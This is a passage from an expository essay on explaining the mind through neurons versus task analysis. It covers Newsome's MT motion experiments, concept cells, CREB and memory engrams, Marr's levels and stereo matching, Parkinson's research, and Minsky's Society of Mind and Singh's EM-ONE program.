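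Suppose a cell averages 40 spikes when the dots move in its preferred direction and 30 when they move the opposite way, with a standard deviation of 7 in both cases. The observer gets one count from each kind of trial and picks the higher one as the preferred direction. The difference between the counts averages 10 spikes, with a standard deviation of 7 × √2, or about 9.9. If the counts follow a bell curve, the observer will be right about 84 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation for each proportion of moving dots gives a curve of the observer's accuracy, which the experimenters could compare with the monkey's performance on the same trials.

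Most cells were about as sensitive as the monkey, and a few were more sensitive. This is surprising because a monkey has many such cells, and averaging 100 cells with independent noise should make its judgements ten times as precise. But the cells' noise is partly shared. In 1994 Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and Newsome found an average correlation of about 0.12 between pairs of MT cells. At that correlation, averaging any number of equally sensitive cells makes the judgement less than three times as precise.

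Sensitive cells might still play no part in the decision, so *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons in macaque MT* (1996) compared trials with the same display, including displays with no overall motion. When a cell fired a little more than usual, the monkey was slightly more likely to choose that cell's preferred direction. The relationship was weak for individual cells but clear across 299 cells in four monkeys.

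The strongest evidence came in 1990, when Daniel Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed a tiny current into MT while monkeys watched the dots. They stimulated places where neighbouring cells preferred the same direction, and the current biased the monkeys' judgements towards that direction. Two years earlier, Newsome and Edmond Paré had destroyed part of MT with a toxin. The monkeys became much worse at judging motion but not contrast, though they recovered over some weeks.

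Jonas and Kording's transistors seemed tuned to brightness, but nobody had shown that the tuning affected anything. Newsome and his colleagues did show an effect in MT. When they used a current to change the cells' activity, the judgement changed too. But the current must have excited a cluster of cells, so the experiment shows what a small group of similar neurons does, rather than a single one.

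The work explains where the monkey's evidence about motion comes from, but not how the monkey knows what to do with it. If the trainer reversed the rule, so that the monkey had to look left for rightward motion, the cells in MT could keep firing exactly as before while the monkey learned the new rule.

### Cells for people and places

Around 1969 Lettvin told his students at MIT an invented story about a brain surgeon who removes every "mother cell" from a patient's brain, so that the patient loses the concept of his mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells, and neuroscientists have since used that name for the idea that a brain has a special cell for each familiar person or thing. Barlow criticised the idea in 1972, stating in his fourth dogma that it takes several active cells to represent a scene, much as it takes several words to describe one.

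In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Leila Reddy and colleagues published the most famous evidence on this question, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Eight patients with severe epilepsy had electrodes deep in the temporal lobe so that doctors could find where their seizures began. The researchers showed them pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, usually about 90 in a session. They recorded from 993 cells or small groups of cells, and 132 responded to at least one picture. Of these, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing, usually a person. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a mask, and her written name.

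A cell that responds to both a face and a string of letters is responding to something very like a concept, which fits Barlow's comparison with words. But each concept must involve a great many cells. If each person or landmark in the pictures had exactly one cell among 100 million, which is probably too low a count for that part of the brain, the chance of finding even one such cell in all these sessions would be less than one in a thousand, and the researchers found dozens. For the same reason, the Halle Berry cell very likely responds to other things that the patient wasn't shown.

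These cells are in and around the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. Patients who have lost most of it can still recognise people they knew before, so recognition probably doesn't depend on these cells. They may help link a person to new memories. The recordings don't explain how the brain learned that the face and the name belong together, or how someone uses the concept to answer a question about her films.

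### Ruthless reductionism and memory

Barlow told researchers to study nothing smaller than cells, but the philosopher John Bickle wants them to study molecules too. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003), he argued that neuroscientists had already reduced memory consolidation, the process that makes new memories last, to molecular mechanisms. On his view, which he calls ruthless reductionism, researchers explain a behaviour by changing a molecule or a type of cell in a living animal and measuring the effect on the behaviour, as long as known steps connect the change to the behaviour. Psychology helps them identify the behaviour and design the test, but Bickle thinks it has nothing left to explain once they have the molecular explanation.

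Minsky told Kuhn there were about six levels between neurons and thoughts. *Laser Lights and Designer Drugs* (2020) argues that experiments can link the mind to cells and molecules "in a single bound". Memory is the best case for this, because researchers have followed it from a single synapse to the behaviour of a whole animal.

Eric Kandel, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2000, studied the sea slug *Aplysia*, which has only about 20,000 neurons. When something touches the slug's spout, it pulls in its gill. One shock to the tail strengthens this reflex for minutes, and several spaced shocks strengthen it for days. The shock makes other neurons release serotonin onto the touch-sensitive cells. The serotonin raises the level of cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule, inside those cells. This sets off a series of reactions that make the cells release more transmitter with each spike.

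For a memory to last, the reactions must also reach the cell's nucleus, which happens when the shocks are repeated. There they activate CREB, a protein that attaches to a particular DNA sequence and turns on nearby genes, and the cell then grows new synapses. In slug neurons in a dish, one dose of serotonin normally strengthens a synapse for minutes, and five spaced doses strengthen it for at least a day. To test CREB's role, in 1990 Pramod Dash, Binyamin Hochner and Kandel injected the nucleus with many copies of the DNA sequence, which acted as decoys and kept CREB away from the genes. One dose still strengthened the synapse for minutes, but five doses no longer produced the lasting strengthening.

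Mammals have a similar process. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that short bursts of rapid electrical pulses strengthened synapses in the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits, in some cases for hours. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation. At many of these synapses it depends on the NMDA receptor, the channel that made Beniaguev and colleagues' model neuron so hard to imitate. When the receiving cell is at rest, a magnesium ion blocks the channel. The channel passes current only when the transmitter glutamate has arrived and the receiving cell is excited, so it detects when both cells are active at the same time. Calcium then flows in and starts the reactions that strengthen the synapse.

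In 1994 Roussoudan Bourtchuladze, Alcino Silva and colleagues studied mice that lacked the main forms of CREB. A normal mouse that has been shocked in a box freezes when it returns there. The altered mice remembered the box about as well as normal mice for up to an hour, but did much worse a day later. In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, Bickle (2021) counts this line of work among the field's successes. Researchers later added extra CREB to some cells in the amygdala, a brain structure important for fear, in mice. These cells were more likely than their neighbours to become part of a new fear memory. When Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues killed them in 2009, the mice lost the memory, but killing a similar number of cells at random did not erase it.

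In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues used light to reactivate a fear memory in mice. They engineered the mice so that active cells in part of the hippocampus would make a light-sensitive channel, except while the mice had a certain drug in their food. They withdrew the drug, gave the mice shocks in one box, and restored the drug so that no more cells would become light-sensitive. They then put the mice in a different box, which the mice had no reason to fear. The mice froze when light from an optical fibre activated the cells that had made the channel. The following year Ramirez, Liu and colleagues marked the cells that were active while mice were in one box, and reactivated those cells while the mice received shocks in another. The mice later froze in the first box, although they had never been shocked there.

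These cells very likely carry part of the memory. But Liu and colleagues picked them by when they had been active and did not need to know what any of them represented. Someone who can't read could mark every book that people took off a library's shelves on Tuesday and put the same books out again on Friday. Readers would have Tuesday's information back, but the person would still not know what the books said. Similarly, the experimenters did not learn which cells represented the walls or the smell of the box, or how a mouse might combine two memories to find a shortcut.

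CREB has a similar limitation. It has much the same role in a slug's touch reflex and a mouse's fear of a box, so it can't explain the difference between the two memories. It even helps the liver make sugar during a fast. What an animal remembers depends on which cells change and how they are connected, while CREB helps explain why the memory lasts. Bickle is therefore largely right about consolidation, but he is wrong if he thinks little about memory remains to be explained at higher levels.

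In 2025, Andrea Terceros, Priya Rajasethupathy and colleagues found that mice need one protein, CAMTA1, to keep a memory over days, and two others, TCF4 and ASH1L, to keep it over weeks. In the same year, Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues used electron microscopes to study hippocampus cells that had been active while mice learned. More of these cells' output terminals made contact with several cells at once than those of other cells did. The active cells showed no strong tendency to connect with one another, although many neuroscientists would have expected one.

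Bickle has since softened his position. Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022) write that ruthless reductionism describes the first two decades of the field and that new tools have expanded its experiments. They now prefer to drop the idea of levels and treat molecules, cells and circuits as parts of one system. In sharp contrast to Minsky, Bechtel (2022) still argues in *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing* that explanations should go down to chemistry, because the reactions inside a neuron help determine how it processes information.

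### Problem solving and language

Nobody has explained in terms of single neurons how people solve problems or use language. Until recently there were hardly any relevant recordings. In 2022 Esther Kutter and colleagues recorded from patients with epilepsy who were doing arithmetic, and found cells that distinguished addition from subtraction regardless of how the instruction was written. In 2024 Mohsen Jamali and colleagues found cells in the prefrontal cortex that responded to words with related meanings as patients listened to sentences. The responses depended on context and differed between words that sound alike, such as "sun" and "son".

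These cells show that the brain represents some of the elements of arithmetic and language, but an explanation would also have to describe the procedure. To add 37 and 48, most people add 7 and 8, keep the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 4 and 1. A cell that fires for addition might fire the same way for 2 + 2 as for 37 + 48. Its firing would not explain why the harder sum takes longer, or why someone who forgets to carry gets 75.

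Critics shouldn't make too much of this failure. Barlow wrote about interactions between cells and never expected one cell to explain a skill. Researchers also can't study language in rats, and they can record from single cells in people only when a patient has electrodes or brain surgery for medical reasons. Limited access explains less of the failure to account for problem solving, because monkeys and rats solve problems too. These abilities probably depend on many cells working together over time. That counts against explaining them one cell at a time, but an explanation based on many cells would still be neuroscience.

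### Straightening a child's eyes

Defenders of research on cells often reply that doctors have to change brains as well as understand them. *From Cats to the Cortex* says Hubel and Wiesel's work helped develop treatments for some visual disorders. One example is infantile strabismus, in which a baby's eyes point in different directions. A surgeon can straighten the eyes at almost any age, but children who have the operation late rarely learn to see depth by comparing the views from the two eyes.

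Recordings from single cells suggest why. In the visual cortex, one neuron can respond to the same part of the scene through either eye, as *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* explains. Hubel and Wiesel made young kittens squint by cutting an eye muscle, and reported in 1965 that only about 20 percent of the cells in these cats' visual cortex responded to both eyes, compared with about 80 percent in normal cats. Both eyes were healthy and received normal light, but the cells had lost their connections to one eye or the other because the two eyes' signals no longer matched.

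This is a reason to operate early, and a European study tested whether that helps. In 2005 Huib Simonsz and colleagues reported that 13.5 percent of children scheduled for surgery between six months and two years of age passed a simple test of depth vision at age six, compared with 3.9 percent of those scheduled for it at about three to five years. The benefit was small, since most children in both groups failed the test.

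Doctors could have discovered the advantage of early surgery just by comparing children, and the surgeon operates on muscles, not neurons. The recordings explained why straight eyes are not enough for depth vision. Restoring depth vision in an older child would require making cortical cells respond to both eyes again, and a theory of what depth vision is for would not help much with that.

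## Marr's levels and the case for starting from the task

Recordings from kittens with misaligned eyes helped explain why children with crossed eyes lose depth vision, but not how a healthy brain gets depth from two flat images. David Marr (1945–1980), an English neuroscientist who began by studying cells, came to think that nobody would work this out without first analysing the problem the brain has to solve. He turned the argument Minsky made in interviews into a method and tested it on vision.

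### From the cerebellum to Minsky's laboratory

In 1969 Marr published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. He proposed that it is a memory for motor skills and that each of its 15 million output cells can learn more than 200 patterns. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), he wrote that the theory might well be correct but had disappointed him because it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. An engineer could learn from it that the arm would need a large, simple memory, but not what to store there.

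Marr also became disappointed with recordings from single cells. Barlow's first dogma had excited him, and in the 1960s he expected the reductionist approach to succeed. But he thought the 1970s brought no discoveries to match those of the previous two decades. Hubel and Wiesel turned to anatomy, and Barlow turned to experiments on perception. Charles Gross and his colleagues did find cells in a monkey's cortex that responded to hands, but Marr objected that "finding a hand-detector certainly did not allow us to program one".

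Marr gave up on recording from neurons a little early. About ten years after he wrote this, Newsome and his colleagues used an electric current to change monkeys' judgements of motion. His standard was also an engineer's, since a doctor may be able to use a discovery that doesn't help anyone write a program. But it is a useful test of whether somebody understands a procedure, and the discovery of the hand cells didn't meet it.

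Marr thought the best way to find out why a task is difficult is to try to do it. In 1973 he went to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Minsky had brought together people and a powerful computer for this purpose. The first thing he learned there was that vision is hard. Physiologists had found cells that respond to edges, and few people suspected that finding edges might itself be a problem. But when programmers tried it on real images, textured surfaces produced many false edges, and real edges sometimes faded out halfway along.

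### Three levels

Marr worked out his levels with Tomaso Poggio, a physicist who studied the vision of flies. Poggio recalled that in the spring of 1976 they started from a distinction he had made with Werner Reichardt between circuits, algorithms and the behaviour of the whole animal. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Someone describing behaviour might report that a fly turns by a certain amount towards a small moving spot, but someone analysing the computation would also have to explain why turning by that amount brings the fly to its target.

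Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels, with one for mechanisms and another for the hardware that carries them out. In *Vision* Marr reduced these to three, which he illustrated with a cash register:

| Level | What it has to explain | The cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | what the device computes, and why that suits the task | it adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill |
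| Representation and algorithm | how it writes the input and output, and the steps between them | decimal digits, added from the right, carrying where necessary |
| Hardware implementation | which physical parts carry out the steps | gears in an old register, transistors in a new one |

It is easy to leave something out when stating a task, even for a cash register. Marr justified the register's use of addition with four rules: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, paying for them in two piles doesn't affect it either, and returning an item cancels its price. He wrote that these rules define addition, which is not quite true. A faulty register that starts again from zero at 100 dollars, so that 60 and 70 make 30, obeys all four. The definition also needs at least the rule that buying something more always raises the bill.

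The levels also help match a puzzle to the right kind of explanation. A person who stares at a light bulb and looks away sees an afterimage, mainly because of the physical machinery of the eye. When a person looks at the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box, the face that seemed to be in front suddenly seems to be at the back. Marr accepted that part of the explanation must be a circuit with two stable states. But a flip-flop also has two stable states, so explaining what people see also requires the fact that two different boxes fit the drawing equally well.

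### Matching the two eyes' images

If a person looks at a nearby finger with one eye and then the other, the finger seems to jump against the background. The brain judges distance using disparity, the difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images. To measure disparity, the brain must first work out which points in the two images match.

In 1960 Bela Julesz showed that people can see depth without recognising anything. He had a computer fill a square with random dots, copy it, shift a patch in the middle slightly to one side, and fill the gap with new dots. Each image alone looks like noise, but when each eye sees a different one, the patch appears to float in front of the rest.

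Suppose four identical dots lie on a flat surface. They appear at positions 2, 5, 6 and 9 in the left eye's image and at 3, 6, 7 and 10 in the right eye's. Any left dot could match any right dot, so there are 16 possible matches, but only four are correct. The table gives the disparity for each possible match.

| Left dot | with right dot 3 | with right dot 6 | with right dot 7 | with right dot 10 |
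|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | −6 | −3 | −2 | 1 |

In *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, Marr and Poggio (1976) solved the problem with two facts about the world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot has at most one partner (uniqueness). Matter holds together, so most surfaces are smooth and disparity changes smoothly almost everywhere (continuity). In the example, uniqueness leaves 24 ways of pairing all four dots, one of which gives every dot a disparity of 1. If the two middle dots exchange partners, the disparities become 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the surface would have to jump forwards and backwards within a few dots, so continuity favours the first pairing, which is correct. This is the computational theory, and it contains nothing about neurons.

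For the algorithm, Marr and Poggio used a network with one cell for each possible match. A cell starts on if each image has a dot at the position being matched. Nearby cells with the same disparity excite each other, which implements continuity. Cells that would give one dot two partners inhibit each other, which implements uniqueness. In each round, the algorithm takes the number of a cell's active neighbours at the same disparity, subtracts twice the number of active cells that inhibit it, and adds 1 if the cell was on at the start. The cell is on in the next round if the total is at least 3.

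Suppose a correct match has eight active neighbours and two active rivals. Its total is 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, so it stays on. A false match with three active neighbours and two active rivals gets 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and goes off. Correct matches therefore have fewer active rivals in the next round.

Marr and Poggio tested the network on random-dot images in which half the points were black. They allowed seven possible disparities, so each black dot had one correct match and, on average, three accidental ones. The network's initial state was disordered, but by the fourteenth round it showed the stepped shape hidden in the images.

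At the hardware level, Marr and Poggio ran the algorithm on a digital computer, which stored the state of each cell in memory. Real neurons could also run it. Marr and Poggio predicted that if they do, physiologists should find layers of cells, each layer sharply tuned to one disparity. Cells should excite others in the same layer and inhibit those in other layers along the eyes' lines of sight.

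They soon decided that people's brains use a different method. In 1979 they published a second algorithm, which matches the coarse features of the images first and uses eye movements to bring finer details into range. Marr wrote that the evidence against the first algorithm and for the second came mainly from experiments on what people see. Both algorithms used the same theory of the task. Later recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys found some competition and cooperation among cells tuned to depth, so the first algorithm may partly describe how the brain works.

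Starting with the task worked well here. The uniqueness and continuity constraints explain why matching is possible, and Marr and Poggio could keep them when they changed the algorithm. But the theory fitted both algorithms, so it could not show which one people use.

### Feathers and flight

Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, and wrote, "It just cannot be done." Understanding why feathers and wings have their shapes requires aerodynamics. Similarly, he thought, anatomy and recordings can show how a retinal cell behaves, but not why it should behave that way.

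He was thinking of the ganglion cells that compare the light at the centre of a small area with the light around it. As a much simplified example, take a row of points with brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20. For each point, add the brightness of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own. The third point gives 10 + 20 − 20 = 10 and the fourth gives 10 + 20 − 40 = −10, while the second and fifth give 0. The result is zero where the brightness is even and changes from positive to negative at the edge, so one can find edges by looking for the change of sign. A cell that does roughly this responds weakly to a plain wall and strongly near an edge.

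Marr (1982) extended the comparison in *In Defense of the Approach*, the imaginary conversation that closes the book. Inventors who built flapping wings had copied the bird without understanding it. They made real progress only when they understood how air produces lift on a wing. Marr added that this theory of lift explains how both a bird and a Boeing 747 fly, but not a gnat, which stays up in a different way.

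The comparison is a fair criticism of someone who studies only feathers, but few neuroscientists study neurons so narrowly. Lettvin and colleagues considered the frog's need to catch flies when they examined its nerve fibres. A theory that covers both a bird and a 747 also can't explain how the two differ. To find out how a pigeon turns in flight, a biologist has to study its muscles and feathers, with aerodynamics as a guide.

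### One theory for each task, or many methods

Marr and Minsky agreed that theory should come before recording, but they disagreed about what a theory should be. Minsky expected many overlapping methods. In his introduction to Minsky (1991), Patrick Winston wrote that Minsky wanted researchers to build systems from diverse parts. Marr wanted a precise statement of one task and, if possible, a proof that the method works.

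*A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) proposed that people think with large structured chunks of knowledge, called frames. A frame for an elephant called Clyde might have places for his colour, weight and appetite. Marr called the idea "fundamentally flawed by its mechanism-based thinking". He complained that nobody had shown what frames can and can't represent, or which problem they solve. This is close to Minsky's own complaint about neuroscientists. Marr thought Minsky had also started with the machinery, though in Minsky's case it was software.

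Minsky in turn thought that Marr's work on vision "hit up against the problem of knowledge representation", according to a remark in *Marvin Minsky*, a collection of quotations. Marr had postponed that problem because he had concluded that a brain can work out an object's shape without knowing what the object is for. He reached this conclusion after hearing the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington, in October 1973, describe patients with damage to the left or right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. Those with damage on the right could recognise a bucket from the side but not from above, and vehemently denied that the view from above could be a bucket. Many of those with damage on the left could not name the bucket or state its purpose, but they could convey that they saw its shape correctly from either angle.

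The two men's views were closer than these criticisms suggest. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished two types of theory. A Type 1 theory states what a process computes and why, separately from any algorithm. A Type 2 theory describes many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". His example was protein folding, in which many small forces act on a long chain and almost any of them may be decisive at some moment. He warned that some abilities, perhaps including grammar, might have only a Type 2 theory. In *Vision* he was more hopeful about grammar and treated the linguist Noam Chomsky's rules for English sentences as a computational theory.

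Marr also agreed with Minsky that knowledge must come in larger chunks than most psychologists had allowed. He gave the example of a fly buzzing on a window while John picks up a newspaper. Readers immediately guess that the fly is in danger, because they know a newspaper is a light, flexible object as well as something to read. Marr thought that people must therefore describe a thing in several ways at the same time. Minsky had made the same point about a telephone.

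Minsky and Marr disagreed mainly about what to do when no precise theory is in sight. Minsky would build something with several methods and see how well it worked. Marr thought a large program could hide a simple theory that somebody should have found, and he advised working on easier problems first. He thought most early programs in artificial intelligence, including Slagle's, were too simple to be interesting as theories or worked too poorly to impress, though he granted that Slagle's work led to a useful system for algebra. Marr's advice served him well in studying how two eyes perceive depth, where physics supplies the rules. Nobody has found comparable rules for common sense, so Minsky's expectation of many methods is more plausible there. Even protein folding gives Minsky some support, because programs that learned from known structures now predict many folded shapes very well without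 a short theory of how a chain folds.

### Why patients with Parkinson's disease move slowly

Neuroscientists have far better tools than in Marr's time, and can switch chosen cells on and off with light. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), the neurologist John Krakauer and four colleagues argued that these tools have made Marr's advice more urgent. Switching cells on and off can show that they cause a behaviour. But they wrote that researchers need careful experiments on the behaviour itself to find out which processes make it up, and that in most cases they should do these experiments first.

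One of their examples is the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease, who lose cells that make the chemical messenger dopamine. This slowness has at least two possible explanations. Fast movements are usually less accurate than slow ones, so patients might slow down because they would otherwise miss. Or they might still be able to move quickly and accurately, but no longer find it worth the effort.

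Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer tested this in 2007 by asking patients and healthy people to reach for targets at set speeds. If patients were slow because they had become inaccurate, they should have missed more often than healthy people when moving at the same speed. They were just as accurate, but they needed more attempts to produce the required number of fast movements. Mazzoni and his colleagues concluded that the patients could move at normal speed but, through no decision of their own, had become more reluctant to use the energy it took.

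This result required no recordings from neurons, but it changes what a physiologist should look for. It points to reluctance rather than inaccuracy as the cause, which suggests searching for cells that set how vigorously an animal moves rather than cells that guide the hand. In 2015 Babita Panigrahi, Joshua Dudman and colleagues found such signals in the striatum, a part of the brain that receives a great deal of dopamine. As mice lost their dopamine cells, their movements became less vigorous and the signals weakened.

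Parkinson's disease also shows that an effective treatment can come before the analysis of behaviour. In 1960 Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz found very little dopamine in the striatum of patients who had died. The following year, doctors began treating patients with L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. They had an effective drug more than four decades before anyone did the reaching experiment. Krakauer and his colleagues are right that the behaviour had to be analysed before anyone could say what dopamine does for movement, but the chemists didn't need that analysis to discover that patients lacked dopamine.

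### Neurons as a guide to algorithms

Philosophers had used multiple realizability to argue that psychologists don't need to study the brain, and Marr's levels can seem to support that view. The philosopher Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski objected to it in a 1988 article and in their book *The Computational Brain* (1992). They argued that even if an algorithm can run on many machines, it doesn't follow that researchers can discover the brain's algorithm without studying the brain. Most tasks have far too many possible algorithms to consider, and facts about neurons can rule many of them out.

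One such fact is that neurons are slow. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond, while a person can recognise a picture in about half a second. At five milliseconds a step, that leaves time for about 100 steps in a row, so the brain must do a great deal at the same time. People therefore can't recognise a picture by comparing it with 10,000 stored pictures one after another, though a program that did this might work perfectly on a computer.

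Marr accepted that the algorithm depends on the hardware as well as on the task, and he made his first algorithm for depth a network because networks suit brains. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, likewise denied that the levels are strictly separate. In the closing conversation of *Vision*, Marr's imaginary critic asks what happens if neurons can't easily carry out the best theory of a task and use a worse one instead. Marr replies that this has probably happened with judging shape from shading, where people may use a "poor man's version" of the mathematics. He still thought the full theory helped in finding the poorer one.

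That reply weakens Marr's position more than he seems to have noticed. If neurons can influence which problem the brain solves, as well as how, then even the top level is not independent of them. A theorist can still begin with the ideal solution, but has to check whether people compute it.

Training a network is another way to find the rules. Qian and Sejnowski (1989), in *Learning to Solve Random-Dot Stereograms of Dense and Transparent Surfaces*, trained a network on random-dot images, and it learned the uniqueness and continuity rules. This is good evidence that Marr and Poggio had found the right rules for such images. It also shows that a machine can learn the rules without a theorist writing them in, although somebody had to choose the examples and the task.

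### Broadbent and the network models

Psychologists soon used Marr's levels in an argument about memory. In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model in which one network stores all its memories in the same set of connections. After training on many slightly different dogs, it responded strongly to a typical dog that was not in its training, and it could also recall particular dogs that had appeared often. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent replied in the same journal that the model belonged to Marr's lowest level. He argued that a theory with a separate record for each memory might predict the same behaviour, in which case psychological experiments could not decide between the two, and the network would be only one way of building the memory.

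Rumelhart and McClelland answered that Broadbent had left out the middle level. Their model specified how a memory represents and retrieves what it has learned, so it competed with other theories about algorithms. They also compared older psychological theories to Newton's mechanics, which describes large objects well but only approximates the behaviour of the particles underneath. In some conditions the approximation fails, and the lower-level theory makes different predictions.

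Broadbent's objection is correct whenever two models predict exactly the same behaviour. These two kinds of memory predict different behaviour, because storing something new in a shared set of connections can damage what those connections already hold. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums with the number 1, such as 1 + 4, and then on sums with the number 2. The network quickly lost the old sums as it learned the new ones. Children don't forget in this way, so the network's prediction was wrong. The result still settles the argument with Broadbent in Rumelhart and McClelland's favour, because a model that predicts different behaviour from another theory, even wrongly, is more than an implementation of that theory.

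### Models and mechanisms

David Kaplan and Carl Craver, two philosophers of science, argued in 2011 that many successful models in neuroscience don't explain anything. In their view, a model explains a behaviour only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism that produces it, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. The correspondence can be rough and incomplete, but there must be some.

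They used a model of finger movements as an example. Most people can wag their index fingers slowly in two steady ways, either as mirror images or in parallel, with both fingers going left and then both going right. If they start in parallel and speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to the mirror pattern. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with an equation for φ, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles:

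dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The mirror pattern is φ = 0 and the parallel pattern is φ = π. Near π, a small deviation grows or shrinks at the rate a − 4b. If a = b = 1, the rate is −3, so small errors disappear and the fingers stay parallel. If b falls to 0.2, the rate is +0.2, and errors grow until the fingers reach the mirror pattern, which is stable in both cases. If b falls relative to a as the fingers speed up, the equation predicts the switch. But a and b don't stand for anything in the brain or the hand, so Kaplan and Craver concluded that the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

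Mazviita Chirimuuta, another philosopher, replied in 2014 that some questions can be answered without describing the parts involved. A person who asks why cells in the eye compare the centre of an area with its surroundings may want to know what the comparison is good for. Explaining how it saves signals or reveals edges answers that question. Marr's "why" questions are of this kind.

Kaplan and Craver's rule is still right for Marr's middle level if the aim is to explain people. In that case, the steps of an algorithm for seeing depth must correspond to something in people's brains.

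### Brains that fit no description exactly

Kriegeskorte and Douglas go further and question whether the right description has to exist. Marr took his levels from computers, but evolution and development don't have to produce a brain that fits any abstract description perfectly. It may therefore be impossible to understand thinking without considering neurons, or neural circuits without considering their function. Kriegeskorte and Douglas want researchers to build models that perform a task and then test them against both behaviour and brain activity.

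Marr's best answer is his Type 2 theory, which allows for systems that nobody can describe simply. An imperfect description can also be very useful, as long as researchers find out where it fails. The continuity rule works for most of what people look at, because most things have solid surfaces. It fails for dots scattered over two transparent sheets, one behind the other, because neighbouring dots often differ in depth, yet people can still see both sheets.

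## What cognitive models have explained without neurons

Minsky complained that neuroscientists seldom had a theory of thinking to test. Many researchers who do start with thinking build cognitive models, which are procedures or sets of equations that reproduce how people or animals think or choose, without specifying neurons. Unlike most of Minsky's own theories, the best of these models predict particular choices, mistakes or response times, so an experiment can prove them wrong.

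### The Society of Mind and K-lines

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as a huge collection of simple processes, which he called agents. An agent is about as complicated as a small piece of a computer program, and no agent is intelligent on its own. In this theory, all mental activity consists of turning agents on and off (Singh, 2003, *Examining the Society of Mind*). One kind of agent compares the current situation with a goal and turns on others that might reduce the difference. Another kind, the censor, blocks lines of thought that have led to trouble before.

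Minsky worked out his theory of memory in more detail. In *K-Lines*, Minsky (1979) proposed that when a person has an idea worth keeping, the brain makes a K-line ("knowledge-line") connected to the agents active at that moment. Activating the K-line later turns those agents on again and partly restores the earlier state of mind. The book's section *K-Lines* compares this to repairing a bicycle with red paint on one's hands. Every tool the person uses gets marked red, so next time they can get out all the red tools before starting. But a wrench that didn't fit would be red too, and Minsky admitted that K-lines would need a cleverer policy about what to mark.

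Liu, Ramirez and their colleagues later did something very like this by using light to reactivate a fear memory in mice. This is probably the best evidence for Minsky's idea, and it comes from the kind of neuroscience he dismissed, but many other theories of memory would predict the same result. Minsky didn't work out how much faster a K-line should make someone at a second, similar problem, or which mistakes it should cause, so psychologists had little to test. Singh knew of few attempts even to program much of the theory, partly because Minsky had scattered its mechanisms throughout the book.

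### Critics and selectors

*The Emotion Machine* (2006) is about how a mind switches between ways of thinking. A critic recognises a type of problem, and a selector turns on the mental resources that suit it and turns others off. Minsky told the Terasem audience that anger, for example, turns off long-range planning and most diplomacy rather than adding anything mysterious to rational thought. This lets the person act faster.

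Minsky arranged these processes on six levels. Minsky, in *Levels of Mental Activities*, a draft chapter of the book, illustrates them with Joan, who is crossing a street on her way to deliver a report:

| Level | What happens in Joan's mind |
|---|---|
| Inborn reactions | she hears a sound and turns her head |
| Learned reactions | she sees a car coming and knows it is dangerous |
| Deliberative thinking | she considers what to say at the meeting |
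| Reflective thinking | she thinks back over her decision to run across |
| Self-reflective thinking | she is uneasy about being late, because she keeps track of her plans |
| Self-conscious emotions | she wonders what her friends would have thought if her bad knee had failed |

The table is a sensible way to sort Joan's thoughts, but it gives no evidence that a brain has exactly six levels. When readers asked whether one needs to separate reflective from self-reflective thinking, Minsky answered "probably not".

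Only a small part of this ran on a computer. In his doctoral thesis under Minsky, *EM-ONE*, Singh (2005) used a slightly different list of six layers and built the lowest three, for reacting, deliberating and reflecting. The program controls two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink. It has a library of short stories that Singh wrote by hand, describing, for example, what happens when a robot grasps a stick. A critic finds a difference between Green's surroundings and its goals, searches the library for a story in which an action removed a similar difference, and proposes that action.

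In the thesis's main example, Green has the goal of completing a table but can't attach a leg with one arm, so it signals for help. Pink arrives, misclassifies the scene as an attempt to take the table apart, and starts to remove a leg. Green's reflective critics trace the mistake to Pink not having seen the first attempt. When Green tries again in front of Pink, Pink's program infers the right goal, and Pink holds up the table while Green inserts the leg.

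The critics in Singh's program worked only when a situation matched their patterns exactly, so a slightly different description of the same scene could stop them from working. He suggested removing the upper layers to see whether the program did worse, but he left this and all other systematic evaluation for later. He died the next year. Minsky said in 2008 that he had found no funding for a full version, which he thought might, after five or six years' work, do some of the things a four-year-old does. Morgan, who had built much of the robots' world, continued to work on critics and selectors (Morgan 2013).

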